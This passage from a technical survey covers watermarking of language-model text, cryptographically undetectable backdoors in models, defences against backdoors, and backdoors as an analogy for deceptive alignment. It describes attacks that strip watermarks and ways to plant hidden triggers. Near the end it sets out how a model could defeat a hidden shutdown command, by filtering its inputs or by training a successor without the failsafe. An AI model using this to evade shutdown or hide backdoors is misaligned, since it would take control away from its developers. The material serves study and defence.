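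*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) handles this by defining forgery more narrowly, as a text that the detector accepts even though no sufficiently long stretch of it is close to any answer the forger has seen. The sentence with the added "not" therefore isn't a forgery. Even an unforgeable mark shows only that the model wrote something similar, so a company that wants to disown an altered quotation needs to compare the exact words.

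### Why a determined attacker should win

The theorems above assume a limit on how much the attacker edits. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), including Barak, removed this limit. They call a watermark strong if no efficient attacker can remove it without seriously lowering the quality of the output, and weak if it resists only a specified set of changes. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

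One assumption is that the attacker can judge quality by computing a score $Q(x, y)$ for any answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that a long series of these changes can reach any good answer. More precisely, this random walk has to "mix" quickly, so that after a feasible number of steps the current answer hardly depends on the original one.

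Under these assumptions, for every watermarking scheme, an efficient attacker can turn a marked answer into one that is almost certainly unmarked and scores at least as well. The attacker needs neither the key nor a model as good as the marked one. The attack works because a detector with few false alarms can flag only a small fraction of all good answers. Once the walk's position no longer depends on where it started, it is probably at an unflagged answer.

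The attacker only has to preserve the text's quality, not its meaning. A student, for example, can use a different essay if it gets the same grade. This makes the theorem easier to prove than one about paraphrasing, but it also limits the theorem's scope. A propagandist may need to spread one particular false story. They could write that requirement into the prompt, but this leaves fewer acceptable answers, and it may then be harder to get from one to another by small steps.

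Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, because judging an essay is usually easier than writing one. They also imagine a user adding arbitrary conditions to a prompt until only one good answer meets them all, which would leave a capable model no choices in which to hide a mark. In experiments on a small Llama model, their attack lowered the average detection score for Kirchenbauer's watermark from 6.2 standard deviations to 1.6, and GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original texts.

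In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) dispute both assumptions. To test mixing, they applied up to a thousand successive changes to a text and asked language models which of two originals it came from. The models eventually got all 4,555 cases right, so the walks still depended on where they started. The best automated judge of quality scored only 77% against human judgments on F1, a standard measure of accuracy. On average the attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, or 10% if human reviewers also had to agree that the text had kept its quality.

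These results show that the attack was unreliable with the models of the time, but the mixing test is weaker evidence than it looks. An attacker only has to reach an unmarked text, which can happen long before the text stops being traceable to the original. The marks disappeared in a quarter of cases, even though the original was still traceable in every case. The finding about judges is a more serious problem for the theorem, but it is also the finding that better models are most likely to overturn.

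Weak watermarks can still help developers keep AI text out of training data, trace a text that someone has copied verbatim, and make cheating less convenient. Barak (2023) makes the same point about his own result in *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*.

### Marking ideas instead of words

A student can ask ChatGPT for a term paper in French and put the result through Google Translate. Translation replaces every word, so the detector feeds the wrong inputs to its pseudorandom function and gets only noise. Pseudorandom codes don't help either, since they need a fair share of the original tokens to survive. Aaronson uses this example to explain why he wants a semantic watermark, which would mark the ideas in a text, but he considers even how to define one an open question.

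A definition of a watermark on ideas would have to specify when two texts, possibly in different languages, express the same ideas, and which changes the mark must survive. It would also need a measure of entropy for ideas, because a model can word an explanation of photosynthesis in many ways but has few choices about which ideas to include.

The shortage of choices limits what any semantic watermark can do. Suppose an essay question has 1,000 sensible outlines, the model chooses each equally often, and the watermark doesn't change these probabilities. If the detector always recognises a watermarked outline, it will flag an honest student's outline with probability at least 1 in 1,000 over the choice of key, because that is how often the model would have chosen that outline. To reach that minimum, each key would have to single out one outline, so everyone who used the model for that question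 would hand in the same one.

Current attempts replace the exact words with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Kodama and colleagues derive the key for each step from the embedding of the preceding text, so a paraphrase usually produces the same key and unrelated text a different one. In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) combine embeddings of the context and of each token with secret random matrices. They report particularly good results against translation, but text quality stays competitive only when the mark is fairly weak.

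Other schemes mark whole sentences, but they can still fail when someone rewrites a full paragraph, since the rewriting may merge or reorder the sentences the detector relies on. *PMark* (2025) describes most existing methods as nearly powerless against such rewriting. *SAMark* (2026) attributes the problem to random seeds that change at each step of the text, and instead derives each sentence's seed from the sentence itself.

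These schemes count two texts as having "the same meaning" if their embedding network maps them to similar vectors. Their robustness is therefore an experimental finding about particular networks and paraphrasing tools. Nobody has yet supplied the definition that Aaronson asked for.

### Watermarks in use

OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's scheme. Aaronson says the company worried, among other things, that customers would dislike watermarking and leave for a competitor. In 2024 OpenAI also said that translating the text easily defeats the watermark, and that watermarking could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

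Google DeepMind did deploy a similar scheme in Gemini, as part of SynthID. SynthID draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, in which pseudorandom scores decide each match. Averaged over keys, every candidate has the same chance of winning, so each token keeps its original probability. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) therefore classes the scheme as distortion-free for single tokens, and notes that detection doesn't require running the language model. In 2024, Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini answers, in which users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers almost identically.

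That test provides good evidence about quality but little evidence about catching cheats. In late 2025, people who wanted to use the detector still had to apply to Google, and Aaronson complained that the company rarely granted access. Many of his colleagues had been begging him for a way to check their students' essays.

A watermark detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% will wrongly flag about ten students if 10,000 hand in honest essays. A flag is weaker evidence when fewer students cheat. If the detector also catches 400 cheats, about 2% of the flagged students are innocent, compared with 38% if it catches only 16. Lowering the false-alarm rate to one in a million reduces the expected number of wrongly flagged students to 0.01, and by Aaronson's formula the detector needs only about twice as much text.

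Some governments now require providers to mark AI-generated content. The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and an amendment that year gave systems already on the market a few months longer. The marks have to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, an important qualification if Zhang and colleagues are right. California's AI Transparency Act, which lawmakers postponed to the same August date, requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool. It covers images, video and audio but not text.

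## Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model, unlike a watermark, which is a hidden signal in the model's output. Suppose a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank can test the model's accuracy on old applications, but it learns little from those tests about how the model handles rare inputs. The company could have built the model to approve any application in which the last few digits of the requested amount follow a secret pattern, then sell the pattern to applicants. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used an example like this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* to ask whether the bank could ever discover the backdoor.

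### What counts as undetectable

In their definition, a backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms. The first trains a model $\tilde h$ and outputs it with a secret key. The second uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ for which $\tilde h$ gives the opposite answer. As with undetectable watermarks, the backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has only a negligible advantage in distinguishing $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained model $h$.

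The strength of an undetectability guarantee depends on what the tester can access. A black-box tester can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. A white-box tester also has all the model's weights, so white-box undetectability is much harder to achieve.

Both versions are computational, meaning that they hide the backdoor only from efficient testers. Statistical undetectability also covers testers with unlimited computing power. It requires the honest and altered weights to have nearly the same probability distribution. The difference is measured by the total variation distance, which is the largest advantage any test could have. If this distance is 0.01 and a coin toss decides which kind of model an auditor receives, the auditor can identify it correctly at most 50.5% of the time.

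### A signature check inside the model

The black-box construction works for any model whose inputs have room for a digital signature. The dishonest trainer treats each input as three parts: some content $w$, one bit $y$ and a string $\sigma$ as long as a signature. The altered model contains a public key and uses it to check whether $\sigma$ is a valid signature on $w$ and $y$:

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if the signature is valid}\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

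To get a particular answer, the trainer sets $y$ accordingly, signs $w$ and $y$ with the secret key, and writes the signature into $\sigma$. This changes at most one more bit than the signature contains. In a photograph with a million pixels, a 4,000-bit signature would fit into the lowest-order bits of 4,000 pixels, where nobody would see it.

No efficient tester can tell the two models apart if the signature scheme is secure. The models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found a difference would have forged a signature. Secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions do.

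Even someone with the weights can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, because the public key doesn't help them forge a signature. Watching the trainer use the backdoor doesn't help either, since old signatures can't be used to make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. But a white-box tester may well recognise the signature-checking circuit among the weights, and would then know that the model has a backdoor without being able to use it.

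### A key hidden in the random numbers

To fool white-box testers, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a simpler kind of model, a network with one hidden layer whose weights come from a random number generator and never change. Training adjusts only the final layer. In the version called random Fourier features, each hidden unit computes

$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big),$$

where $g_i$ is a list of normally distributed random numbers and $b_i$ is a random shift. The network's answer is the sign of a weighted sum of these cosines.

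A dishonest trainer chooses a secret vector $k$ and draws each $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, in which $g_i\cdot k$ is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to the input shifts the angle inside every cosine by an odd number of half-turns. If $g_i\cdot k$ is 2.5, for example, the angle grows by two and a half turns, and a cosine of 0.8 becomes −0.8. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer does too, whatever the final layer has learned.

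Distinguishing these vectors from unaltered ones is a form of the continuous learning-with-errors problem. An efficient test would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating short vectors in arbitrary lattices. The rest of the training is unaltered, so anyone who could recognise an altered network could also recognise altered vectors by training the final layer on top of them and testing the resulting network. The proof therefore applies to testers who have the weights and the training data.

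A second construction uses ReLU hidden units, which output $g_i\cdot x$ when it is positive and zero otherwise. The network compares the average of these outputs with a threshold. The trainer makes the weights $g_i$ vary slightly more along one secret direction, which involves only a few of the input's coordinates. Adding that direction to an input raises the average above the threshold, so this backdoor can turn a refusal into an approval but not the reverse. Finding the direction is an instance of the sparse principal component problem, which is hard if the planted clique problem is hard.

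In both constructions, a single example reveals the secret, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and use the difference on any other input.

### What the key is worth

A trainer who plants nothing also passes every test for undetectability, so undetectability alone does not make a backdoor useful. The backdoor must also let its owner do something that other people can't, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether the white-box constructions do this. Christ and Gunn, whose pseudorandom codes appeared in the last section, noticed that in the cosine construction someone without the key can do better than the owner. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) credit them with this observation in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

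A rough calculation makes the problem plausible. For inputs of 10,000 numbers, one setting of the construction gives a key that changes 10 of them and moves the input a distance of about 6.3. But the entries of $g_i$ are typically around 1 in size, so changing just one number by 1 turns a typical cosine's angle by about a full circle. That scrambles the hidden layer, so trying a few such changes should be enough to find one that flips the answer. Anyone can also raise the average in the ReLU construction by scaling up the whole input, although this changes every coordinate.

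The undetectability theorem still holds, but it makes the flaw worse. If an efficient attack without the key worked on altered networks and failed on honest ones, it would itself be a test for the backdoor. The theorem rules out such a test, so the attack must also work on honest networks, which means they were already fragile.

This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying robustness. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that a classifier could be indistinguishable from a perfectly robust one even though a small change to any input would fool it. The signature construction supports this argument for black-box testers, but the cosine construction doesn't support it for white-box testers, because the honest networks there are not robust against changes of that size. Aaronson said in 2025 that the technical issues with the paper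 needed more work to clarify.

Bogdanov and colleagues made the missing condition part of the definition. Their backdoors concern pairs of different inputs to which a model gives almost the same output, and they define the strength of a backdoor as

$$\frac{\text{smallest gap between outputs that an efficient attacker without the key can reach}}{\text{largest gap between outputs when the owner uses the key}}.$$

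A backdoor is meaningful only if its strength is above 1. They put the strength of the cosine construction below 1, using the corresponding measure for flipped answers.

### Hiding from unlimited computing power

The new construction works for networks with many layers and is statistically undetectable. It applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix that compresses $n$ numbers into a much smaller number, $m$. Training never changes this matrix.
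- The later layers stretch or shrink distances only by limited factors, so they can neither merge points that are far apart nor separate points that are very close.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Engineers use random compression because it roughly preserves the distances between data points. The second condition is more restrictive. A network that sorts pictures into ten categories will probably have to compress again in a later layer, which can merge distant points. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore trained their demonstration network to output an embedding instead of a category.

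The trainer picks a secret pattern $z$ of $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, and draws every row of the matrix so that its product with $z$ is almost zero. For example, the row $(0.8,\,1.3,\,0.5)$ has a product of exactly zero with the pattern $(+1,-1,+1)$. Its product with the pixels $(100,\,40,\,7)$ is $80+52+3.5=135.5$. Adding the pattern changes the pixels to $(101,\,39,\,8)$, but the product is still $80.8+50.7+4=135.5$. With only three entries, anyone could find the pattern by trying all eight possibilities. With thousands of entries and many rows, an efficient method for finding any pattern nearly as good would also solve worst-case lattice problems efficiently.

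An altered matrix doesn't have exactly the same distribution as an honest one. Some random matrices happen to have more of these patterns than others, and the procedure produces those matrices too often. Much of the proof goes into showing that the number of patterns varies little from one random matrix to the next. Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that, up to logarithmic factors, the total variation distance between honest and altered models is at most of order

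$$\sqrt{m/n},$$

while the strength grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$, divided by $\sqrt{nm}$ and by the distortion of the later layers.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, a distance of 0.01 needs a compression ratio $n/m$ of 10,000. A network that takes in a million pixels would have to reduce them to 100 numbers in its first layer. The backdoor's strength would be around $2^{10{,}000}$ before the divisions. More compression makes the backdoor stronger and better hidden, but the network retains less information about each picture.

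A distance of 0.01 is also far from negligible in the cryptographic sense, and an efficient test comes close to achieving it. The auditor squares all the weights in the first layer and adds them up. Each row of a backdoored layer has almost no component along $z$, which lowers the total by about $m$. In the example, an honest total would be about 100 million, with random variation of about 14,000, and the backdoor lowers it by 100. The auditor would learn almost nothing from one model, but would begin to notice the backdoor if they could examine around 10,000 models from the same trainer, each altered with fresh random numbers.

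In the demonstration, the network compressed pictures of clothing from 784 pixels to 256 numbers, a ratio of about 3. The same rough formula gives a distance of 0.57, so the theorem offers no real assurance that the alteration was hidden. In separate experiments on a single layer, Bogdanov and colleagues planted patterns in matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, then ran several search algorithms. The best results from the three methods they compared directly with the planted pattern left gaps 200 to 400 million times larger than the planted pattern did. The planted patterns are far stronger than the theorem provides for at these sizes, but they are not statistically hidden, because an unlimited search could find them. The researchers think it plausible that no efficient test could detect them, but leave the question open.

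The backdoor also gives the owner only limited control. Adding $z$ to a picture changes every pixel by one level, and adding a large multiple of $z$ makes the picture visibly noisy, but the network's output barely changes in either case. This could cause false matches or missed changes in a sensitive system, though the owner can't use it to choose the model's output or to make one person's photograph match another's. The paper also leaves open whether a backdoor of this kind could give more control.

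The construction also has a legitimate use as proof of who trained a model. The trainer reveals $z$, and anyone can run the model on $z$ and on an all-zero input and see that the outputs are nearly the same. No one else could have found such a $z$ efficiently. Once $z$ is public, others can present it too, so a trainer who wants to repeat the proof needs a zero-knowledge version, which convinces the checker without revealing $z$. This gives models something like the publicly checkable mark that Aaronson wanted for text.

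### Backdoors that enter through training data

All the constructions so far require the attacker to control the model's weights or random numbers. An outsider who can only add bad examples to the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The trigger rule determines which inputs set off the bad behaviour.

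Suppose the attacker needs 10,000 labelled examples to install a rule. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples of their own, drawn from the same distribution, can run the same training procedure and get a second model with the same backdoor. The defender has therefore learned the rule, with the same guarantee on error rate as the attacker's model, and can check whether an input is a trigger by running this copy on it. So if a rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, poisoned labels can't install it. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't change this, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

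Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An easy rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule depended on whether a sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Kaneko also tried three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The table gives accuracy on new inputs with 10,000 poisoned triggers, where guessing would score 50%. The first two rows give the range over the four models, and the other rows give the average.

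| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but failed on new ones, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore fails on this rule, but a specialised algorithm might still succeed, because lists of 16 numbers are far too short for cryptographic security.

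The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes the defender has representative labelled examples, including examples of triggers, which access to the weights doesn't provide. If the trigger is a single password, a labelled example of it already contains the password, and a defender without such an example gains nothing from the theorem. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstructing a rule from discovering that a backdoor exists. The theorem is more useful after an incident, or when red-teamers have already found some triggers and want the general rule behind them.

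Kaneko also tested whether a defender could get the examples from the model itself. In this experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. The defender used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers and labelled each one by whether the model misbehaved. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples. With nine, it sometimes failed within the 10,000-example limit, and with ten it usually failed.

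### What auditors can no longer hope for

If one-way functions exist, someone who controls a model's weights can plant a backdoor that no efficient testing can rule out. The signature argument doesn't depend on the architecture, so in principle this applies to language models as well as loan classifiers. Testing can still catch crude triggers and ordinary failures, but passing every test is no evidence against a carefully built backdoor.

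Auditors who can read the weights have better prospects. The 2022 theorems rule out reliable detection only for networks with one hidden layer of random weights, and at least in the cosine version, the backdoor gives its owner no advantage. The 2026 theorem covers deeper networks with a fixed, compressing first layer, but its guarantee is strong only when the compression is extreme. Today's language models fit neither description because training adjusts their early layers too.

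Attempts to hide backdoors in more realistic models have relied on impractical methods or offered weaker guarantees. Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to language models in 2024 using indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling a program to hide its workings. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) that this method remains impractical. It also requires even honest models to contain scrambled circuits, and an auditor who found one in an ordinary model would have good reason to be suspicious. Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic circuits into transformers, the architecture behind current language models, so that no efficient attacker with the weights can find a trigger, but Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that this construction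 is not fully white-box undetectable. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues' own method targets modern image classifiers, and the evidence that it stays hidden is that it survived several existing defences. Nobody has proved whether an ordinarily trained language model can hide a backdoor from every efficient reader of its weights.

Auditing the training run instead of the finished model can still miss a backdoor. In both the cosine and the compression constructions, the trainer can run exactly the agreed code on the agreed data and cheat only in the random numbers. A bank that demanded proof of correct training would therefore also need to supply the random numbers itself or have several parties generate them jointly. This works only if the bank knows which training procedure the company should have used. If it hired the company for its expertise, it has no agreed procedure to check against and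 may have to rely on defences that try to disable a backdoor without first detecting it.

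## Removing a backdoor without finding it, and hidden shutdown commands

A bank that can't tell whether its model has a backdoor may still be able to make the backdoor useless. Defenders can attempt at least four different tasks:

- Detecting: deciding whether a model contains a backdoor.
- Reconstructing: learning the rule that determines which inputs are triggers.
- Neutralising: getting a safe answer on one particular input, or flagging that input as a trigger, without changing the model.
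- Removing: producing a new model that lacks the backdoor.

Detecting a backdoor, finding a trigger for it and removing it are different tasks, and someone can succeed at one and fail at another. An auditor who reads the weights may detect the signature-checking circuit described in the last section, but can't produce a trigger. If the attacker hides signatures in the lowest-order bits of photographs, the bank can neutralise the backdoor by replacing those bits with random ones. This hardly changes the pictures and works even if nobody suspects a backdoor, but only against signatures hidden in those bits. For language models, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines removal as making the model answer prompts that contain the trigger as though the trigger were absent, without changing its other behaviour.

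### Correcting an answer by asking other questions

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The method builds on work from the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$ but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, you pick a random $u$, use the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then use it again to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$), so if you repeat this with fresh values of $u$, the most common result is almost certainly correct.

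An attacker would choose where to put the errors. They could corrupt every sum that starts with one particular $x$, which would spoil the first query every time but affect only one sum in $n$. A defence against backdoors therefore needs each individual query to be spread over all possible inputs. Randomised smoothing, an older defence that averages the model's answers on inputs close to the one of interest, doesn't meet this requirement, because an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood without noticeably lowering the model's average accuracy.

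Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues found suitable queries for cases where the true answer is close to a linear function of $n$ numbers. To get the answer at a point $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, each uniformly distributed over the allowed inputs. The defender queries the model at both points and extrapolates linearly from its answers to $x^*$, then repeats the process and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on $n$, and the defender needs no labelled examples. Learning the function from scratch would take at least on the order of $n$ examples.

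This method loses accuracy. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, half of all random points lie more than 0.993 from the centre. If $x^*$ is at the centre, the two query points are probably almost equally far from it, and extending a line from two such points magnifies any error in the answers. To guarantee an answer within $\delta$, the theorem requires a model accurate to $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. With 100 inputs, if a model predicts prices to within \$1, the corrected prices are guaranteed only to within \$2,000, and the attacker can choose where in that range the answer falls. If the noise in the true data is benign, the defender can use labelled examples to estimate the attacker's bias and subtract it, which makes the answers right on average.

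A second method cleans the whole model at once, for functions of $n$ yes-or-no inputs coded as $+1$ and $-1$. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the inputs. The method requires the true function's non-zero weights to have size at least $\tau$. If the suspect model and the true function both fit the data with a mean squared error of at most $(\tau/6)^2$, their weights for any parity differ by at most $\tau/3$. Parities with non-zero weight in the true function therefore have weights of size at least $2\tau/3$ in the suspect model, and all others have weights of size at most $\tau/3$, so the attacker can't hide a real parity or add a false one. The defender queries the model to find the parities with large weights, discards the model, and estimates those weights from clean examples.

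The new model is guaranteed to have almost the same probability distribution whichever sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplied. Some of its answers may be wrong, but the attacker has almost no influence over which ones.

These conditions are demanding, and the theorems are far from covering language models. The second method covers decision trees of depth seven on 128 input variables, but only if the suspect model is wrong on at most about one input in 590,000. Both methods assume uniformly distributed inputs and a true function with a known kind of structure. The defender can test the model's accuracy on a sample, but usually has to assume the structure. If the true function has no structure, querying the model on some inputs reveals nothing about the others, and the defender might as well train a new model.

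Correcting individual answers may be easier than producing a clean model. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved a related result about inputs that fool a model with no planted backdoor. Under cryptographic assumptions, a defence that computes after seeing the input succeeds on some specially constructed tasks where every fixed model published in advance with the same training budget fails.

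### Defence compared with learning

In the work above, the attacker chooses the input but has no control over the true function. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, reverse this in a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class.
2. A random draw from the distribution fixes the trigger $x^*$.
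3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to say which. They can read the function's full description.

It matters that the attacker chooses $f$ before seeing $x^*$. In the class of functions that output 1 on a single special input and 0 everywhere else, an attacker who saw $x^*$ first could make it the special input of $f$ and give $f^*$ a different one. The defender would then see a function with one special input and an unrelated test input in both cases, and could only guess whether the function was $f$ or $f^*$.

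If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, $d$. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it also determines how many examples a learner needs. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. The defence is to learn the function again from about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random examples labelled by the suspect function, then compare the new prediction with the suspect answer. A sample of that size has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an altered input, and a majority vote over many samples deals with the bad ones. If $d$ is 1,000 and the attacker alters one input in a million, each sample has 200,000 examples and the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time. If the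 attacker can alter one input in $d$, they can use a distribution over $d$ inputs that the class can label in every way, and flip just one label. Every labelling is then equally plausible, so the defender has nothing to go on. This is the sense in which defence is exactly as hard as learning.

A defender limited to polynomial time can still protect any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. Some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently, though the proof uses an artificial class of random functions. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a valid $f^*$, but no efficient algorithm can learn them. Christiano and colleagues have no natural example.

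They do give a natural class where defence is much faster than learning, namely decision trees with uniformly random inputs. The defender runs the tree once and rejects the input if it ends at a very deep leaf. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker can change the answer on fewer than one in $2^{38}$ inputs. If $f$ and $f^*$ both reached their answers on $x^*$ within 19 questions, they would disagree on every input that gives the same answers to those questions. That is at least one input in $2^{38}$, more than the attacker can change, so one of the two trees must use at least 20 questions on $x^*$. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree less than 0.1% of the time, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree.

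Efficient defence is impossible for general polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Obfuscation makes two programs indistinguishable whenever they behave identically. The attacker starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function. They could replace its key with a "punctured" key, which works everywhere except at $x^*$, and hard-code the correct answer for $x^*$. The program would behave as before, so the obfuscation would hide the change. The attacker then flips the hard-coded answer. The punctured key reveals nothing about the correct answer at $x^*$, so no efficient defender can detect the flip either.

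### Where the analogy with deception strains

Christiano and colleagues study this game because of deceptive alignment. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes this as an AI intentionally behaving well in training so that it can be uncooperative later. In the analogy, $f$ is a cooperative model, $f^*$ is a deceptive one, and $x^*$ is a rare input on which the deceptive model misbehaves. Checking inputs one at a time suits this case because a developer can run a monitor alongside the model.

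The weak point is the assumption that the trigger is random. In a deceptive model, what triggers misbehaviour would depend on the architecture and the training data, which gives no reason to expect it to be random. The learning defence may work only because random resampling avoids a random trigger. It also retrains on the model's own answers, even though a similar learning process supposedly produced the deception.

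Christiano and colleagues have more hope for defences like the decision-tree check, which look at how the model reached its answer. A monitor might detect the mechanism a model uses to infer that it is no longer in training. But an example by Thomas Read rules out one simple version, a monitor that looks for unusual signals at individual gates. His formula gives the wrong answer on a single input, yet every gate in it receives every combination of signals at least one time in eight on random inputs, so the monitor would miss the trigger. Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game, because they can inspect the whole training process. In the circuit construction, anyone with the original key could easily find the trigger.

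### A shutdown command the model cannot find

Aaronson suggests that developers could plant backdoors themselves. Suppose a company trains a model to switch itself off when it receives the instruction ROSEBUD456, and hides the instruction so well that even the model would need astronomical time to find it by examining its own weights. If the model started killing people, the company could shut it down by sending the instruction.

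The model can defeat the command without finding it, however. In Aaronson's first counterexample, the model wraps itself in code that overwrites anything resembling a shutdown command. In the second, it trains another AI with the same goals but without the command. If the training examples don't contain the command, the new AI won't learn to obey it. Christiano and colleagues' learning defence works for much the same reason, since it relearns a function from that function's ordinary answers. A general method for removing undetectable backdoors from models would therefore also help a model remove its own failsafe.

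Aaronson asks how to define an unremovable backdoor, and suggests one that a model can remove only by giving up capabilities it would otherwise keep. But an equally capable model without the backdoor probably exists: the one the company would have trained if it had left the backdoor out. Unless that model is hard to find, the backdoor could be removed without losing capabilities.

Ordinary backdoors may not be hard to remove. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, found that vision models store backdoors separately enough from other tasks that a defender can erase them with little loss of performance. When the defender didn't know about the attack, the method relied on reverse-engineering the trigger. Good cryptography would prevent that, so the result doesn't settle whether a defender could remove the cryptographic backdoors Aaronson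 considers.

A wrapper could also work with little loss of performance. It might paraphrase every message before the model reads it, which would destroy a secret string but preserve most requests. The model would get worse at tasks that depend on exact text, such as checking passwords. Its goals determine whether it would accept that loss, and a model that expected people to shut it down might accept a much larger one. A usable definition therefore needs a fixed threshold for the loss instead of a guess about what the model wants.

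### Watermarks that are costly to remove

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) defines unremovability with such a threshold. Anyone who downloads a model can disable Aaronson's watermark by replacing the software that picks the tokens, so this scheme puts the watermark in the weights. The definition uses a game in which a challenger watermarks the original weights $x$ and gives the result to an attacker, who returns new weights $x'$. The attacker wins if $x'$ carries no watermark and the quality loss $L(x,x')$ is at most a set limit $\ell$. The watermark is unremovable if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning.

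Their scheme adds a small random number to each token's bias, a fixed amount in the model's last layer that makes the token more or less likely. These numbers form the key. The detector adds up the key's numbers for the distinct tokens in a text. To erase the mark, an attacker has to move the biases back towards their original values without knowing which direction that is. In a space with one dimension per token, almost every guess is nearly perpendicular to the right direction. For a vocabulary of $n$ tokens, removal takes a change about $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ times larger than the one that inserted the mark, or nearly 60 times larger for 50,000 tokens, ignoring constants.

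The proof measures quality by the distance between the new biases and the originals, which is only a proxy for how well the model writes. It also assumes that the attacker's uncertainty about the original biases follows a normal distribution centred on the marked ones. For detection from text, it covers only attackers who change only those biases. In experiments on two OPT models, the stronger of two attacks halved the detection rate only when text quality, as scored by another model, fell to 0 out of 100 (unmarked text scored about 60), but that attack just added more random noise.

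A better-informed attacker can do much more. *OpenMarkX* (2025) points out that many open models have no biases in the output layer, so added ones are easy to find and delete. The attacker then knows that the original biases were all zero, which removes the uncertainty that the proof depends on. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) tested a different kind of mark, which a model had learned by training on watermarked text, and found that further training on ordinary text removed it.

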